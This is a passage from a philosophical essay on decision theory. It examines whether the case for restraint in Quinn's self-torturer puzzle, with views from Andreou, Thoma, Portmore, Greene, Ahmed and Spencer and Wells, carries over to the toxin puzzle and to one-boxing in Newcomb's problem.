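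Thoma also denies that preferences settle what it is rational to choose. People usually form preferences after weighing what they like and dislike about each option, and they can get this wrong. Someone who preferred A minus $1 to A would still be foolish to throw away the dollar. But Thoma thinks that this counts against relying on categories too, and a verdict such as "great" does seem open to the same kind of mistake. None of this threatens the case for restraint. Thoma and Andreou agree that a rational person with cyclic preferences must sometimes choose against them, but they disagree about why.

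### Whether a resolution is enough

Several philosophers would advise the self-torturer to choose a stopping point in advance and stick to it. This is again resolute choice, which is much easier to accept here than in the toxin puzzle. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Andreou notes that there is wide agreement that the self-torturer should resist going on, but not that it is rational to drink the toxin.

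Douglas Portmore's December 2018 draft *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* begins with an apparent contradiction. Each week the self-torturer could go up one step and stop there, which he would prefer to staying put, so it seems he ought to advance. But if he always does what he ought to do, then once he leaves 0 he will go all the way to 1,000, which is worse than never having started. So it seems he ought not to leave 0.

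The first half of this argument looks at what the self-torturer could do after advancing, and the second at what he would do. Portmore rejects both tests and thinks we should compare only the outcomes that the self-torturer could bring about while responding appropriately to his reasons. Suppose a man called Quintin has reached 50 and has resolved to go no further. He could reach 51 by accident, but he can't choose an accident. Otherwise, he would have to reconsider his resolution because he wants another $10,000, which is the desire he made the resolution to resist. Portmore argues that this would be an inappropriate response to Quintin's reasons, so it can't be what Quintin ought to do, even though he would prefer to be at 51.

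Portmore allows people to reconsider when something relevant has changed, partly because of an example from Andreou. A woman books a yoga retreat, knowing that when the time comes she will want to work on her dissertation instead. If she then thinks carefully and ranks the dissertation higher, it's hard to see why canceling would be irrational. Quintin has no such excuse, because his preferences haven't changed since he made the resolution.

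A resolution can keep Quintin at 50, but it doesn't explain why he should have chosen 50. Portmore calls a setting a preferred stopping point if the agent prefers it to both 0 and 1,000. Setting 1 meets this condition, so Quintin would need a further reason not to stop there when his life would be much better at 50. Both Andreou's categories and Thoma's rule would give him one.

Portmore also concedes that if Quintin could take a pill that would make him flick the dial to 51 by accident and then stay there, he should take it, because he would prefer the result. This is awkward because it implies that he ought to take a pill that moves the dial but ought not to move it himself. And if someone offered him a new pill every week, he would be back in Quinn's puzzle and would have to resolve to stop taking the pills.

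## Whether the case for restraint supports taking one box

The self-torturer is a good example of someone who can rationally choose one option while preferring another, but it is less clear that his case supports taking one box. In their reviews, Spencer and Gallow explain which puzzles Andreou's chapter compares and what question it addresses, but not how she argues or whether she would take one box or two. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on choice over time, which she revised in 2025, does not list the chapter. Any fuller version of the argument is therefore a reconstruction from her other work, and we can't use it to determine which choice the chapter supports.

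One plausible reconstruction starts with the self-torturer, who has to settle for a dispreferred option wherever he stops, so choosing one is not always a mistake. The toxin drinker is harder to defend, since she has an option she prefers to all the others, and only her earlier plan counts against it. In the Newxin puzzle the agent never had a plan. If it is rational for her to refuse the smaller prize, this must be because people who would refuse it tend to do better. Newcomb's problem is then much like a Newxin puzzle in which the agent can't see what is in the box. Someone who accepts every step will take one box, but each new case lacks something that made the previous one convincing.

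A remark in Andreou's encyclopedia entry suggests how far she might extend the case for restraint. She thinks rationality requires people to avoid self-defeating behaviour, and requires them to favour their earlier intentions only when that is necessary to avoid such behaviour. This clearly applies to the self-torturer. Whether it applies to the toxin drinker depends on what counts as self-defeating. If it means making a series of choices that leads to an outcome you find unacceptable, pouring the toxin away is not self-defeating, since you keep your health and whatever is in your account. But if it includes reasoning in a way that costs you a million dollars, the standard picture is self-defeating in the toxin puzzle, and arguably in Newcomb's problem too.

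### Whether the one-boxer has to settle for less

Under the rule in Andreou's 2023 book, an agent should settle for a dispreferred option only if she would have to do so whatever she chose. Someone who finds the dominance argument compelling prefers two boxes to one, and there is no third option to complete a cycle, so she should take both. An evidentialist should take one box, because she prefers it. So under the 2023 rule, nobody should take one box against her own preferences, though Andreou may have thought differently in 2018.

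The self-torturer's small gains lead to disaster, but the two-boxer's don't. This answers a one-boxer who might say that the $1,000 is like one turn of the dial, a small gain that a sensible person gives up for something bigger. Suppose the two-boxer plays a hundred rounds, and the predictor has set up all hundred opaque boxes before the first. If she takes both boxes every time, she ends up exactly $100,000 richer than if she had taken only the opaque box every time, because her choices don't change what is in the boxes. If the predictor instead set up each box after watching the earlier rounds, taking both boxes would make later boxes more likely to be empty, and even under CDT she would have a reason to take only the opaque box until the last round. But the ordinary problem has only one round. Fumagalli, discussing whether rational choice theory defeats itself, classes it as non-sequential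 and notes that most of that debate is about sequential problems.

A case with a different predictor matches the self-torturer much more closely. In an example that Spencer discusses in his review, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. One of the boxes holds $100. If a reliable predictor forecast that she would take one of the boxes, he put the $100 in the other. If he forecast that she would take the envelope, he tossed a coin to choose the box.

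If she is about to take A or B, she should be confident that the $100 is in the other box, and so prefer that one. If she is about to take the envelope, each box has an even chance of holding the $100, so each is worth $50 according to CDT, and she should prefer either box to the envelope. Like the self-torturer, she prefers another option to whichever one she is about to choose, but her preferences change with her evidence, while his stay the same.

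Under CDT, an agent who is evenly split over where the money is may take either box but not the envelope. Spencer reports a strong intuition that she should take the envelope and may not take either box. People who take the envelope always get $40, and people who take a box almost always get nothing. If the intuition is right, she should take $40 while knowing that one of the boxes holds $100. The answer to Andreou's question would then be "yes" in Gallow's wording, since rationality would require an outcome when she could have had one she prefers. It would not be "yes" in Spencer's wording, because the envelope is better than the empty box. James Joyce's chapter in the volume tries to defend CDT against such cases.

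A two-boxer can accept this sort of restraint. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, hold that an ideal agent facing a very similar choice must take the envelope. They think it is sometimes rational to choose an act that another one dominates, so they reject the principle behind the usual case for two-boxing, but they still take both boxes. Their own argument for doing so connects rational choice with the actual value of the options and with what can guide the agent. In Newcomb's problem she can work out which option has the higher actual value and choose it, whereas in the envelope case she knows that one of the boxes is better than the envelope, but not which.

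Their example of a firefighter illustrates the difference. On the way to a fire, she calculates the expected value of entering by each of three doors, but then loses the card with the results. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which was which. She should use the middle door, even though she knows that another door scored higher. If she could remember which door scored 10, she would have no excuse for using the middle one. On this view, one-boxers have no excuse either, because they know which option is better.

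### Planning before the prediction

The toxin drinker can make her plan before midnight, while it can still affect whether she gets the money. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, however, the agent first hears about the boxes after the predictor has made the forecast.

Suppose instead that she hears about the boxes on Thursday, the predictor studies her on Friday, and she chooses on Monday. On Thursday she has good reason to resolve to take one box, even under CDT, because her resolution can help cause the forecast. But by Monday the forecast has already been made, and under CDT she should take both boxes. This is the toxin puzzle again, except that she doesn't know whether she has won.

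By Gauthier's test, an agent who has resolved to take one box should keep her resolution, while defenders of the standard picture think she should take both. The dispute about the toxin puzzle therefore carries over to Newcomb's problem when the agent could plan ahead. Someone who hears about the boxes only on Monday has no earlier resolution to keep, so the argument from planning does not apply to her.

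She might have made a general resolution years earlier, in case she ever met such a predictor. In the comments on the LessWrong essay *Can you control the past*, an imaginary character called Alice suggests committing to one-boxing right away. Her friend Bob has no objection but doubts that it will be much use, since they are unlikely ever to face this exact situation. According to another passage in the discussion, if they start from CDT, their new way of choosing will lead them to take one box only when the predictor bases his forecast on them after they have adopted it, because they still couldn't influence an earlier forecast.

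Some philosophers who take plans seriously give reasons for restraint that don't extend to Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Michael Bratman thinks a planner should normally avoid changing her plan in ways she will later regret. The self-torturer would regret going all the way to 1,000, so this gives him a reason to stop. But it is hard to see how it could give anyone a reason to drink the toxin, since someone who wins the money and pours the toxin away ends up rich and healthy. An agent who planned to take one box and then takes both also seems to have no reason to regret changing her plan. If she finds the million, she will be glad of the extra $1,000. If she doesn't, she may wish she had been a different sort of person on Friday, but she won't wish she had left the $1,000 behind as well.

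In 2019, Viger, Hoefer and Viger offered an argument for one-boxing that also looks beyond the moment of choice. They compare a decision to a golf swing. A good swing includes a follow-through, although the golfer cannot affect the ball once it has left the club. They think a decision is likewise an extended process, and that a rational person's intentions and other mental states cohere over time. This coherence connects her choice with the forecast, because both have a common cause in her psychology. They conclude that the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken.

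An appeal to character has an advantage over an appeal to plans, since a person's character can shape the forecast even if she has never thought about boxes. But a defender of CDT can accept that character causes both the forecast and the choice, and still point out that taking one box now does not change what is in either. Coherence alone also doesn't seem to favour taking one box. Someone who has always taken whatever money was on offer acts coherently when she takes both, much as a golfer with a bad swing can follow through on it. The one-boxer needs a further reason to think her character is the better one to have, and the obvious reason is that it earns more money.

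### Judging choices or dispositions

Whether that reason is good enough depends on what we judge first, a person's choices or her dispositions to choose. Andreou and Greene explore the second view, on which an act can be rational because it comes from a rational disposition, even if another act would have served her better.

Gauthier and McClennen similarly think that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that best serves her concerns. The toxin puzzle suggests that this may not be to choose, each time, the act that best serves them. Even if we agree on which way of deliberating is most beneficial, we can still ask whether it is rational to follow it when it goes against our preferences, a question Andreou takes up in her 2022 book.

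A story from Parfit shows why someone might deny that the case for restraint supports taking one box. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all anyway so that they can't help the police. He therefore takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He staggers about, says that he loves his children and begs the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive. It was rational for the man to take the drug, but nobody would say that his ravings were rational just because they came from a useful state of mind. A two-boxer can likewise say that one-boxing is an irrational act that comes from a disposition worth having.

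Gauthier and McClennen could answer that the drug stops Moe from reasoning, whereas their agent reasons her way to the act and can see why she is better off reasoning that way. This difference is real, but it doesn't by itself show that she reasons well, since a person can also benefit from reasoning badly.

Greene offers a more systematic defence of the link between rationality and success. On the success-first approach, philosophers test candidate decision theories by how well each would bring about what is ultimately valuable under certain idealised conditions. One-boxing passes only if we test whole ways of choosing and let the predictor respond to them.

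Greene argues that although evidentialists tend to get rich in Newcomb's problem, this doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalise. When both boxes are transparent, an evidentialist takes both, just as she accepts the psychologist's $1,000 in the Newxin puzzle. A good predictor usually foresees this and leaves the larger prize out.

If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who would take one box whatever they saw still average $900,000, while people who would always take both average $101,000. The success-first test, applied to dispositions, therefore implies that the agent should take one box even when she can see inside both.

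One in ten of these successful one-boxers sees an empty box and a box with $1,000 in it, takes only the empty one and gets nothing, knowing that this is the worst thing she could do. The only reason she can be given is that people like her do well on average, which doesn't help her now. Anyone who accepts Greene's approach has to accept this result, and many philosophers will take it as a reason to go back to judging choices.

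### Whether one-boxers are richer because they choose better

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Spencer notes that Andreou and Greene deal with this argument indirectly, through the connection between success and rationality, while Ahmed's chapter defends it directly. Ahmed writes there that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as fire will burn, a line that the dialogue *Newcomb University* quotes.

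Suppose that 100 people take one box and 100 take both, and the predictor is right about 90 people in each group.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 90 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get nothing | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 90 people get $1,000 each | $101,000 |

The one-boxers are far richer on average, but only because the million was already there for most of them and not for most of the two-boxers. Within each of the two middle columns, the two-boxers have $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

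Two-boxers such as Ian Wells conclude that it is unfair to compare one-boxers' winnings with two-boxers'. To judge who chose well, we should compare people who had the same opportunities. Heirs are richer than orphans, but this doesn't show that they manage money better. Someone facing an empty opaque box could not have won a million, and among people in her position the two-boxers did better.

Ahmed agrees that we should control for opportunities, but disagrees about what they are. Wells relies on what Ahmed calls C-opportunities. An agent has a C-opportunity to get a prize if she gets it because of what she does, or if acting differently would have got it for her or given her a real chance of it. Ahmed thinks we should look at E-opportunities instead. An agent who is still deliberating has an E-opportunity to get something if her confidence that she will get it depends on what she currently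 intends to do. She becomes more confident that she will get the million as she leans towards one box, and less confident as she leans towards two. This is true of everyone who faces a reliable but imperfect predictor, so they all have the same E-opportunities. On that basis, the original comparison was fair, and the one-boxers do better.

Spencer objects that we could improve people's E-opportunities just by deluding them. Suppose poor people in some country have no chance of becoming rich. If we convinced them that hard work would make them rich, they would gain an E-opportunity to become rich but be no better off. Ahmed could answer that the one-boxer isn't deluded, because people who intend to take one box do find the million nine times out of ten. But this doesn't answer Spencer's other point, that someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 clearly has better opportunities than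 someone choosing between nothing and $1,000. An evidentialist may insist that these opportunities aren't the relevant ones, but it is hard to deny that the first person is luckier.

The case for restraint in the self-torturer example doesn't depend on this dispute. Two people with his preferences and the same machine can each stop at any of the 1,001 settings. If one stops at 20 and the other goes on to 1,000, the first has done better with the same opportunities, however we count them. People who take the $40 envelope in Spencer's case also do better than those who take a box, and Spencer points out that the two groups have the same opportunities of both kinds.

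In the toxin puzzle, it matters when we start comparing how people do. Before midnight, anyone able to form the intention has a C-opportunity to win the million. By the next afternoon, only the winners have the money, and those who pour the toxin away do better than those who drink it. Gauthier and McClennen therefore have to start the comparison the night before. A one-boxer who heard about the boxes on Thursday can ask us to do the same for her. If she first heard about them on Monday, she differed from the two-boxers before then only in what she was like, and on Wells's view that made her lucky rather than wise.
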